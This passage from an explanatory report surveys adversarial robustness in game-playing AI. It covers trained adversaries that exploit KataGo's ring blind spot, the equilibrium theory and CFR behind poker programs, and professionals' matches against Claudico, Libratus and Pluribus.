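Wu had suggested that convolutional networks misjudge rings because they pass information only between neighbouring points. A vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition, lets every part of the board exchange information with every other part within a single layer. The researchers trained one from scratch by self-play, without hand-made ring positions. At 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the flying knife, the corner sequence that Shin later used against KataGo.

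Switching to a transformer network did not remove the weakness. The original adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine beat the transformer by hand at the same setting. The researchers also built a ring position on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

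These results suggest that convolution alone doesn't cause the problem, although a much deeper transformer might do better. The other main suspected cause is self-play. Ju, Wu and colleagues in Taiwan got a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). They alternated convolutional and transformer layers, and the measured probability of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded games by the original adversary. But their full-board networks learned from human games, and the test used only old attacks. The KataGo results show that a new network can perform very differently once an adversary trains against it.

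### What attack and defence cost

The table gives results for the newly trained adversaries in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* and for the earlier attack on the May 2023 network. The cost column shows how much training each adversary received beyond the older adversary it started from, in days on a single V100 graphics card.

| Program attacked | Attack | Cost (V100-days) | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
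|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 1,155 | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 1,098 | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 293 | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth adversary | 1,005 | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from early copy | 1,237 | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from original adversary | 211 | 91% | 5% | – |
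| Vision transformer | Ring | 409 | – | – | 78% |

Counting all the earlier training it built on, the adversary that beat the May 2024 network used only 9% as much compute as KataGo. Most of KataGo's compute went into learning to play Go, so the 9% figure doesn't show that attacking takes less compute than defending. In the nine-round experiment, where the compute for attack and defense can be separated, training the network to resist known attacks took only 282 V100-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

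An attacker has the advantage of needing only one attack that works, while the defender has to block all of them. That advantage would shrink if Wu could respond to every attack within a day, because the attacker would have to keep finding new ones.

It is less clear whether attacks became harder to find over time. The ring adversaries for the December 2023 and May 2024 networks started from the same older adversary, yet the later one took about a quarter as much training and did better. The researchers suspect the earlier run was slower because it had a long training schedule and settled on a ring that was hard to improve. The earlier adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, which they took as a sign that Wu's training had narrowed the range of working attacks. But the larger ring also beat the December network, so at least one better attack already existed.

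The nine-round experiment gives stronger evidence that attacks got harder. The first two adversaries did well enough in training to advance to opponents with 1,024 visits, while the fifth to eighth never got past 64. However, some of those runs were short, and the ninth adversary, with more training, reached 512.

### Would more training finish the job?

Wu thinks patches keep falling short because there are so many kinds of ring fight. In the *Beyond the Board* discussion he listed some of the ways they differ: the size of the ring, whether it has an eye, whether the inner group is alive, how many liberties each group has, and whether there is another ring inside the first. Even ten such features with two possibilities each would combine into 1,024 kinds of fight. Normal capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. An adversary typically finds one or two flaws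 and keeps exploiting them, so training on its games leaves the others in place.

A large enough set of examples could plausibly still work. The researchers think this approach might fully protect a Go program, particularly if someone finds a more efficient way to generate attacks. One precedent is the flying knife, which early versions of KataGo misplayed until Wu added positions from the sequence to the program's training. The vision transformer, which trained without those positions, showed a similar weakness. But the flying knife always starts from the same few moves in a corner. Rings can form almost anywhere and in a great many shapes, so covering them would take far more examples.

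More self-play of the usual kind probably won't be enough to remove the weakness. The vision transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger. However, the ring attacks stopped working on boards smaller than 11×11, and KataGo's play on 8×8 is thought to be close to perfect. Enough training can therefore remove the weakness on a small enough board, but full-size Go is a far larger game.

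Other training methods might find more of the flaws without human help. Policy-space response oracles, for example, trains new strategies against mixtures of earlier ones, so a program plays against more than copies of itself. Developers could also update a program while people are attacking it, as the team behind the poker program Libratus did overnight during its 2017 match. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests both approaches but does not test them in Go.

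### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has kept changing since those tests. By July 2026 its newest regular network had trained on about 5.9 billion samples, 38% more than the May 2024 version, and volunteers had started generating games with a larger, stronger network, according to KataGo's training site. Wu was also still fixing individual weaknesses. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page in April 2025, one privately tuned network might miss some of that year's blind-spot fixes, and Go networks in general were still unusually weak at handling very large groups and capturing races.

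By August 2026 KataGo had released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reported fewer misreadings of complicated fights after switching to the strongest of them. The earlier experiment suggests that these networks may still mishandle rings, but they may do better than the researchers' transformer did because KataGo's training data now include ring positions.

Pelrine's July 2024 game appears to be the latest published human win with a ring against a KataGo network trained to resist the attack, and that network was already seven months old. Nobody seems to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against the 2025 or 2026 networks. Shin's wins in July 2026 aren't evidence either way, because he never tried to build a ring. Given how each earlier patch fared, a determined attacker could probably still find a ring that works, but a person who only knows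 the 2022 version of the attack should expect to lose.

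## Poker: how equilibrium play limits what opponents can exploit

KataGo's developers could only fix weaknesses that somebody had already found. Poker researchers tried to avoid this problem by computing strategies that no opponent can beat on average, however long the opponent studies them.

A program that adjusts to its opponent instead of playing an equilibrium strategy becomes exploitable itself. For example, it might call more often, as human players do, against someone who bluffs too much. An opponent who notices can bluff wildly for an hour, until the program calls nearly everything, and then bet only with strong hands.

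### The minimax guarantee

Let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings in a two-player zero-sum game when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y. A strategy can be random, such as bluffing a third of the time. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928, states that

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v

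The number v is the value of the game. The first player has a strategy that wins at least v on average against every opponent, and the second player has one that loses at most v on average. Neither player needs to keep the strategy secret, because an opponent who knows every probability in it still gains nothing as long as the cards and the individual random choices stay hidden.

A small bluffing game shows how this works. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be a winner or a loser, and only she sees it. She can check or bet two more chips. If she checks, she takes the pot if her card is a winner, and Bob takes it otherwise. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his one chip, or he can call by adding two chips, and the same rule determines who takes the six-chip pot.

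Ann should always bet her winning hands. The table shows her average winnings per hand, in chips, depending on how often she bluffs with losing hands and how often Bob calls.

| | Bob never calls | Bob calls half the time | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann never bluffs | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ann bluffs with half her losers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ann always bluffs | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The value of the game is half a chip. If Ann bluffs with half her losers, two of every three bets come from winners. Bob then loses one chip on average when he calls, the same as when he folds, so nothing he does can lower Ann's winnings. If Bob calls half the time, Ann can't raise her winnings by changing how often she bluffs. (Bob has the worse seat, but real poker players take turns in each seat.)

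Suppose Bob notices that Ann always bluffs, so he starts calling every bet. His average loss falls from half a chip to zero. But if Ann then stops bluffing, he loses a full chip per hand, twice what he would have lost by sticking to the equilibrium.

Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play here can win money from an opponent's mistakes. If Bob calls half the time and Ann checks her winning hands, her average falls from half a chip to nothing, and Bob profits whether or not he notices her mistake.

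### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A few lines of algebra solve Ann and Bob's game, but real poker needs an algorithm. The most successful has been counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*.

The regret for an action is how much more a player would have won by taking it, given what the opponent did. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A player chooses rock and loses a point to paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors.

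The player then chooses the next move by regret matching, which makes each action's probability proportional to its total regret so far:

p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

Here R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a, or zero if the total is negative, and the sum runs over all available actions. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses uniformly at random. In the example, the next move is paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player chooses scissors and the opponent plays rock, the regret for rock rises by 1 and the regret for paper by 2. The totals for rock, paper and scissors become 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

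Regret matching would be a bad way to play against someone who knew the rule. Neller and Lanctot point out that such an opponent could do the same calculations, see which move the player favoured and exploit it before the player corrected it. CFR therefore runs as a form of self-play before the program meets any opponent.

Poker also involves a sequence of decisions with hidden cards. An information set is everything a player knows at one decision, including the player's own cards and the betting so far. Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards and at most one bet, has 12 information sets. CFR keeps a regret total for every action in every information set, and repeats these steps:

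1. Use regret matching to set the probabilities of the actions in each information set.
2. For each action, calculate the player's average winnings from taking it there and following the current strategy afterwards.
3. Subtract the average winnings of the current strategy from that point on. Multiply the difference by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead there, and add the result to the action's regret total.
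4. Add the current strategy to a running average.

The weight in step 3 ignores how likely the player's own choices are to reach the information set, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. If the weight included that likelihood, a player whose current strategy never bets would learn nothing about what to do after betting. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets in the separate information sets, so CFR can limit overall regret by reducing the regret in each information set separately.

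The strategy can change sharply from one iteration to the next, but the average over all iterations approaches an equilibrium. To see why, suppose that neither player could have won more than ε extra per game in training by using one fixed strategy throughout. A player's best response to the opponent's average strategy then wins at most ε more per game than that player won in training. Because one player's winnings are the other's losses, the training winnings sum to zero, so the two average strategies are exploitable by at most 2ε in total.

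The proven bound on CFR's average regret is proportional to 1/√T after T iterations, so halving it takes four times as many iterations. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) reports that CFR converges much faster in practice.

### Abstraction and the holes it opens

In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five shared cards over four rounds of betting. The two-player version is called heads-up. Heads-up limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and a common heads-up version has about 10^161 decision points, too many for CFR to visit even once.

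Programmers therefore ran CFR on an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar situations as identical. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the possible cards into ten groups in each round of limit hold'em, based mainly on the chance of winning. Their program ran two billion iterations in under two weeks on four processors and came very close to an equilibrium of the smaller game, but that closeness is only weak evidence of how exploitable it was in the full game.

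No-limit programs also have to group similar bets. *Libratus*, a paper by Brown and Sandholm about their program of that name, gives the example of treating a $501 bet like a $500 one. An abstraction, or simplified version of the game, includes only a few of the nearly 20,000 possible bets, and the program rounds any other bet to a nearby one.

Each kind of grouping can create weaknesses. If the right play is to call with one flush and fold with a slightly lower one, a program that groups them together will misplay at least one.

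Rounding bets causes a different error. Suppose Ann can also bet three chips. Bob should call that bet only 40% of the time, which would limit her to 0.6 chips per hand. If he rounds it down to two chips, he calls half the time, which is correct for a two-chip bet but too often for a three-chip one. Ann can then bet three chips with every winner, never bluff, and make 0.75 chips per hand.

### How exploitable poker programs were

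Researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Before the cards are dealt, one player must bet the big blind and the other must bet a small blind half that size. A player who folds every hand loses the big blind half the time and the small blind the other half, for an average loss of 750 mbb per hand.

In January 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em without using abstraction. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes running a faster variant of CFR on 200 computers for 68.5 days. This variant resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that has done badly can be chosen again as soon as it proves useful. The researchers used the final strategy instead of the average because the final one was less exploitable.

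Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because luck could outweigh an edge that small over a lifetime of play. An opponent who played the best response to Cepheus at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day for 70 years, would play about 61 million hands and still have more than a 1-in-20 chance of not coming out ahead.

Bowling and colleagues also measured how much older programs lost per hand, both to Cepheus and to a best response. These programs included Hyperborean, the university's entry in the annual computer poker competition; Polaris, which had narrowly beaten professionals in 2008; and CFR-BR, an earlier attempt to minimise exploitability.

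| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) | Loss to a best response (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable. Like KataGo, it had a large weakness that its good match results didn't show.

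Cepheus also beat people without modelling them. Among visitors to its website who played at least 500 hands, the most successful fifth lost 87 mbb per hand. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers ranked players on half of their hands and measured their losses on the other half. For comparison, a professional typically aims to win about 50 mbb per hand from a weaker player, although these visitors were not necessarily strong players.

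No-limit hold'em is too large to calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from a program. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) instead tested programs against a simple attacker called local best response (LBR). LBR can look up how often the program would take each action with each possible hand. After every action, it uses these probabilities to update its estimate of which cards the program holds. It then makes the move that would win the most on average if both players only checked or called for the rest of the hand. Because LBR plays legal poker, a perfect opponent must win at least as much as LBR does.

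Lisý and Bowling tested four programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in the 2016 competition but not the winner. With 97.5% confidence, each was exploitable for more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Yet the margin in every match between the top three programs in that competition was less than 24 mbb per hand.

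*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes these results to the rounding of bets, but the original experiments point more to the grouping of cards. Even when LBR used only bet sizes in the program's own abstraction, so nothing needed rounding, it won over 4,700 mbb per hand from two versions of Hyperborean. Rounding still matters. A fifth program, which did not group cards, beat LBR by 536 mbb per hand when LBR used the program's own bet sizes, but lost 2,403 mbb per hand when LBR could use many other sizes.

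A human opponent can't look up a program's probabilities, so these figures overstate what a person would win. They do show that aiming for an equilibrium offers little protection if the program computes it for the wrong game.

### Solving the rest of the hand during play

By the last two rounds of a hand, far fewer continuations remain, so a program can calculate them in more detail. This is called subgame solving. It is harder in poker than in chess, where the best move depends only on the position. Whether Bob should call depends on how often Ann would have bet with a losing card, so he can't decide from the current situation alone.

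Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had followed the precomputed strategy up to the current point in the hand. An opponent could exploit this by playing differently. For example, if Bob assumes that a third of Ann's bets are bluffs, calling and folding look equally good to him, so he might fold every time, and Ann could then bluff with every weak hand.

Libratus, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, used a safer method, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018). It starts with a precomputed strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, and uses it to estimate how much each hand the opponent might hold should win from the current point in the game. Libratus then solves a modified subgame in which the opponent can either play on or take the estimated amount and stop. The opponent would play on with any hand that could win more than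 its estimate against the new strategy, so the solver has to find a strategy that limits what every hand can win.

Brown and Sandholm proved that if these estimates are off by at most Δ, the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing those subgames. Earlier safe methods guaranteed a strategy no more exploitable than the blueprint, but they tended to play too cautiously. Libratus used a method without that stricter guarantee in order to play better.

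From the third betting round on, Libratus treated every hand separately instead of grouping similar ones. After each opposing bet, it solved a new subgame using the exact bet size instead of a rounded one. It also varied its own bet sizes between subgames, so opponents had to keep adjusting. In the first two rounds, it still usually rounded opponents' bets, which left weaknesses they could look for.

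*DeepStack* (2017) describes another program that re-solves the situation as it plays. LBR failed to exploit it in any setting tested, losing more than 350 mbb per hand. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that DeepStack is hard to exploit, because LBR also lost to the fifth program in Lisý and Bowling's tests when limited to that program's bet sizes, even though a full best response with the same bets would have won 90 mbb per hand. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes a stronger test, in which the attacker learns and searches, much like the adversaries that beat KataGo.

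### Where the guarantee stops

The minimax guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games. With three players, one opponent can make a choice that loses money for both itself and the equilibrium player, and the third player gains what they lose.

For example, suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them a chip. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and break even on average. But if two players agree to always match each other, the third is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses an average of one chip per round. Even without an agreement, if two players both have a habit of choosing heads, a third who keeps choosing at random loses just as much.

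Brown and Sandholm cite the risk of collusion as one reason for testing programs in two-player poker. CFR can still run with more players, and *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) applied it to champion multiplayer programs. But the theorem linking low regret to equilibrium applies only to two-player zero-sum games.

Which equilibrium a player chooses can also matter outside those games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the first player in Kuhn poker can bluff with any probability from 0 to 1/3 and still be playing an equilibrium strategy. All of these strategies guarantee the same value. Neller and Lanctot contrast this with a couple who want to go out together but prefer different activities. Going to the film together and going to the football match together are both equilibria, but if each person follows a different one, they end up apart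 and both lose out.

No-limit hold'em, like Go, has an equilibrium, but the game is so large that programs can only approximate it. An approximation can have weaknesses like KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

### Games with far more hidden information

The kind of subgame solving that worked in poker takes too much computation in games with much more hidden information. In hold'em, a player has only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. In Stratego, a board game in which each player sets up 40 pieces whose types the opponent can't see, there are more than 10^33 possible setups.

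Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a Stratego program called Ataraxos that avoids this drawback. In games with hidden information, simple self-play can cycle through strategies, each beating the last, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ataraxos reduces this cycling by limiting how much its strategy changes, with large changes early in training and smaller ones later. During a game, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program plays out possible moves against a sample of these predictions and uses the results to adjust its strategy for the current move.

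In 2025 the Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. The result is strong evidence that a top player can't easily work out a counter-strategy from a few games. It is much weaker evidence that the program can't be exploited, since the adversary that discovered KataGo's ring weakness needed about a million games.

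Human opponents have had more games to adapt in Generals.io, an online war game in which players can't see most of the map. The program that Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public two-player ladder. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 (74%) and 32–18 (64%). Some of its losses may have been unavoidable, because even a perfect player sometimes has to guess what the opponent is hiding.

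## Poker professionals against Claudico, Libratus and Pluribus

Between 2015 and 2019, professionals played no-limit Texas hold'em against three programs that Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University helped to build. The players' pay depended on their results, so they had good reason to look for weaknesses. They beat Claudico in 2015, then lost to Libratus in 2017 and Pluribus in 2019. All three programs started from a strategy computed by methods designed to approach an equilibrium, so this starting point alone can't explain why only Claudico lost.

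### Claudico's misread bets

Claudico played 20,000 hands of the two-player game against each of four leading specialists: Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers mirrored the cards. When Polk played a hand in one room, Les played the same hand in another with the cards Claudico had held against Polk.

The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 92 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Ganzfried, one of Claudico's developers, writes in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) that the lead was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Sandholm called the result a draw. Polk told the Los Angeles Times, in *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), that he doubted the researchers would call it a tie if they had been ahead.

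The players had seen an earlier version of the program play before the match, according to Spice and Watts (2015) in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*. They also spent hours on many nights reviewing the day's hands. Les later said that a player can attack a computer's weak spot as hard as they like, without worrying how ridiculous it looks (Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*).

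Claudico's main weakness was the way it rounded bets. If an opponent bet x, as a fraction of the pot, and the nearest sizes in Claudico's precomputed strategy were A below and B above, the program chose between them at random, rounding down to A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

Suppose an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest sizes are no bet and a quarter of the pot. Then x = 0.2, A = 0 and B = 0.25, so f(x) = 0.05/0.3 = 1/6. Claudico would treat the bet as a check one time in six.

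After a mistake like this, Claudico played a strategy for the wrong pot size. In one hand it had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but was using a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000. It folded an ace and a four, which had about a 33% chance of winning against the human's actual cards, although a call needed only about 25% to be profitable. Polk considered these misreadings Claudico's biggest weakness. Ganzfried wrote that each one was unlikely, but that they could add up against people who were trying to cause them.

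Claudico also made enormous bluffs with badly chosen cards. If three spades are on the table, a bluff works better when the player holds a spade, because the opponent is less likely to have a strong flush. Claudico's calculations for the last betting round largely ignored this. The developers removed its largest bets partway through the match, but Kim told Ganzfried afterwards that the players' analysis showed Claudico had been making money on those bets.

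The players' lead over Claudico did not grow faster as they learned more. *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reports that they were 626,892 chips ahead after 42,100 hands, a rate of 149 mbb per hand. Over the remaining hands, they won only 28 mbb per hand. Luck could account for the drop, and the developers were also refining Claudico's strategy on a supercomputer during the match.

### Libratus and its overnight repairs

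Sandholm and his students then replaced Claudico with a new program, Libratus, written from scratch. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Les, Kim, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay, again with mirrored cards. It won 1,766,250 chips, or 147 mbb per hand, and beat each player individually. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

Each player was guaranteed $20,000 from a $200,000 prize pool, and the rest of his pay depended on how much better he did than the lowest scorer. This gave him a small reason to keep discoveries to himself, but the players shared them. The university gave them records of the hands, and they met for a few hours every night to plan the next day's strategy.

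Meanwhile, a part of Libratus called the self-improver worked on the same day's hands. In the first two betting rounds, Libratus still usually rounded an opponent's bet to the nearest size in its precomputed strategy, and the self-improver reduced the errors this caused. It ranked the bet sizes the four players had used in the first round by how often they used them and how far each was from the nearest precomputed size. It picked three, about as many as the supercomputer could solve in 24 hours, and calculated how to respond to each. If a solution was good enough by morning, the program added it to its strategy. Large gaps sometimes took more than one night to fill.

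These repairs did not depend on guesses about the players' weaknesses, so Sandholm, in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, describes them as working against any opponent. Repairing the handling of bet sizes was also easier than patching KataGo against many kinds of ring, because bet sizes differ only in amount and each added size also reduces the rounding error for nearby bets.

The players noticed the changes. Chou said that whenever they found a weakness, "the weakness disappears the next day" (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*). Kim told Aupperlee (2017, *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*) that they were "literally one step behind Libratus every day". But he said that either Libratus had fixed the weakness they thought they had found, or it had never existed.

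### Luck in one hand and in many

Kim's second explanation is plausible because poker results are so noisy. The p-value for the Libratus match implies that the result of a hand had a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds, nearly 100 times Libratus's average win of 0.147. Over n hands, the expected lead grows in proportion to n, while the typical effect of luck grows only in proportion to √n. The expected lead, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

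z = 0.147 × √n / 14

By this estimate, Libratus would be ahead of an opponent about 54% of the time after 100 hands, 66% after 1,500, 85% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000. Chance limits how reliably the program finishes ahead over a single hand or evening, but matters little over a match of this length. An individual player could still be ahead late in the match. Card Player (2017) reported that Kim was ahead after the team had played nearly 90,000 hands, or about 22,000 each. With four players, the chance that at least one would be ahead at that point was roughly one in five.

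The program's edge was not enormous by human standards either. In 2015, Kim beat another top specialist, Nick Frame, by 139 mbb per hand over 15,000 hands, although luck matters more over so few hands.

The same noise made Libratus hard to study. If a tactic truly gained 200 mbb per hand, the players would need about 20,000 hands for that gain to be two standard errors above zero, and all four together played only about 6,000 a day. A tactic that won one day and lost the next might never have worked. The players also lacked the statistics displays they used online. In *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), McAulay said that they could not tell during play whether Libratus had started folding less, so they waited for the hand records before changing plans, which "cost us a lot of money".

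Claudico sometimes folded after putting in most of its chips, and the players didn't need statistics to spot the problem, because these folds looked wrong as soon as they saw the cards. Libratus seems to have made fewer such mistakes because it calculated a response to the exact bet in the later rounds.

### Whether the players' study worked

The table shows how the match developed. Its figures up to day six come from Business Insider's *Humanity is making a comeback against AI in the ultimate poker showdown* (2017), and the later ones from Computerworld, Spice and Allen, TribLIVE (2017) and Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

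| End of day | Libratus's lead in chips |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82,000 |
| 3 | 193,000 |
| 4 | 151,000 |
| 6 | 51,000 |
| 7 | 231,329 |
| 9 | 459,154 |
| 19 | About 1,560,000 |
| 20 | 1,766,250 |

The best evidence that studying Libratus helped the players comes from days four to six, when they won back 142,000 chips. If Libratus had a constant edge of 147 mbb, the chance of it doing that badly in any particular three-day stretch would be less than one in 50. But a 20-day match contains 18 overlapping three-day stretches, and this one was singled out only after the results were known, so the players may have found a real weakness or just been lucky.

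That night they decided to reraise every hand with a bet size they expected to work well against Libratus. The next day they lost about 180,000 chips. Les and Kim said they were also unlucky, which is believable, since luck alone typically moves a day's result by about 100,000 chips.

Libratus won 93 mbb per hand over the first nine days and 185 over the remaining eleven. The increase matches the players' impression that Libratus kept getting better, but a difference of that size could easily be luck. The humans may also have been getting worse. Each had to play about 1,500 hands a day, often until after 10 p.m., and Kim admitted to making big mistakes near the end because he was upset. Michael Bowling, who led the rival DeepStack project, questioned whether people play their best for nearly a month without a break, according to Financial Advisor.

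The players made one sensible change by becoming more aggressive early in the hand. Sandholm thought they were trying to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest. Libratus also still rounded bets in the early rounds, and its self-improver was adding new bet sizes there.

### Pluribus against five professionals at once

Pluribus played the six-player game, in which an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even on average. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm say they therefore aimed to beat strong humans in practice rather than to find an equilibrium.

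The precomputed strategy took eight days of self-play on a single 64-core server, and it did not change during the match. Pluribus mostly followed it in the first betting round, then searched for a better strategy for the current situation. The search assumed that each remaining player could continue with the precomputed strategy or with one of three versions of it, modified to fold, call or raise more often. This discouraged plans that only worked if opponents played one way. Before acting, Pluribus also calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets would not reveal its cards.

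Thirteen professionals, including all four of Libratus's opponents, played Pluribus five at a time over 10,000 hands and 12 days. Every player, including Pluribus, kept the same alias throughout, so the others could track each opponent's habits. The organisers paid the professionals between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on performance.

Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25, after a statistical correction that removed much of the effect of luck. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97, so Pluribus was probably better than its opponents, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. In a separate experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 32 mbb per hand from them, with a standard error of 15.

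Brown and Sandholm point out that Pluribus won at a fairly steady rate over the 12 days, which suggests the humans did not find a weakness they could exploit. However, they had much less chance to find one than Libratus's opponents. The average player played fewer than 4,000 hands, compared with 30,000 each against Libratus. Comparing the first and second halves of the match would give a standard error of about 50 mbb, so the players could have improved substantially without it showing in the results.

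Pluribus's lack of a guarantee in multiplayer games probably mattered little because nobody tried to exploit it. The professionals did not know who else was playing and were competing for the same money, so they had little opportunity or reason to cooperate against Pluribus. Most hands also come down to two or three players after the others fold, which makes them more like the two-player game, where these methods do have a guarantee. A team that trained together to beat Pluribus would be a harder test.

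### Which parts of the design mattered

Sandholm attributed Libratus's improvement over Claudico to all three of its main parts: the precomputed strategy, the solving during play and the overnight repairs (Communications of the ACM). No match against humans tested these parts separately, but tests between programs give some idea of what each contributed.

Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, only when it solved the later rounds during play. It then won by 63 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 28. Using only its precomputed strategy, it lost by 8, with a margin of error of 15. In a small version of poker where Brown and Sandholm could measure exploitability exactly, solving for an opponent's unexpected bet size instead of rounding it cut exploitability from 1,465 mbb per hand to 119. Claudico had lost many chips because of this rounding. It solved only the final betting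 round during play, which Polk thought was the strongest part of its game.

The value of overnight repair is much less clear. Libratus was ahead after the first day, before it had made any repairs, but one day's result means little. Pluribus won without repairs, though in a shorter match against less organised opponents. If the humans' comeback against Libratus on days four to six came from a real weakness, fixing it may have decided how large the final margin was. If the comeback was luck, Libratus might have won by nearly as much without the self-improver. The evidence is therefore strongest for solving during play. Rerunning the match with the self-improver switched off would test how much the repairs mattered.

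### What professionals learned from solvers

Professionals now study with solvers, commercial programs that approximate equilibrium play. They memorise the recommendations for common situations and look for general lessons in rarer ones, according to Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*. Schult describes how Polk, preparing for a match against Daniel Negreanu, had one group work on an AI-based strategy for the first betting round and another build a database of Negreanu's habits. A strategy close to equilibrium gave him a safe starting point, and he could use the database to find where departing from it would win more.

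People still can't reproduce everything the programs do. Kim estimated that Libratus mixed 10 or 15 bet sizes where a human uses one or two, and told readers on Reddit that this would be "way too complicated for a human to do" correctly (The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*). Solvers have probably helped professionals narrow the gap since 2017, but there seems to be no published match in which professionals beat a program as strong as Libratus or Pluribus over enough hands to rule out luck.

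Players have also had little opportunity to look for weaknesses in Libratus and Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm did not release the code for either program, because people could have used it to cheat in games for money. Nobody outside the project could practise against a copy at home, or train an adversary against one for a million games, as researchers did to expose the weakness in KataGo and other Go programs. Libratus withstood 20 days of study by four experts, but it never faced that kind of attack.

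## StarCraft II: AlphaStar against players who learned its habits

As with Libratus and Pluribus, professionals could not practise against AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. But one professional who had lost five games to AlphaStar beat a new version of it five weeks later by repeating a simple trick.

StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players. Each starts with a base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, soldiers and new technology. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to send scouts to see what the opponent is building. Both players give orders continuously rather than in turns, often several a second, and they have to keep managing the base while the army is fighting elsewhere. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Before the game, each player picks one of three "races" (Protoss,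 Terran or Zerg), which have different units, and most professionals specialise in one.

### Ten wins and one loss

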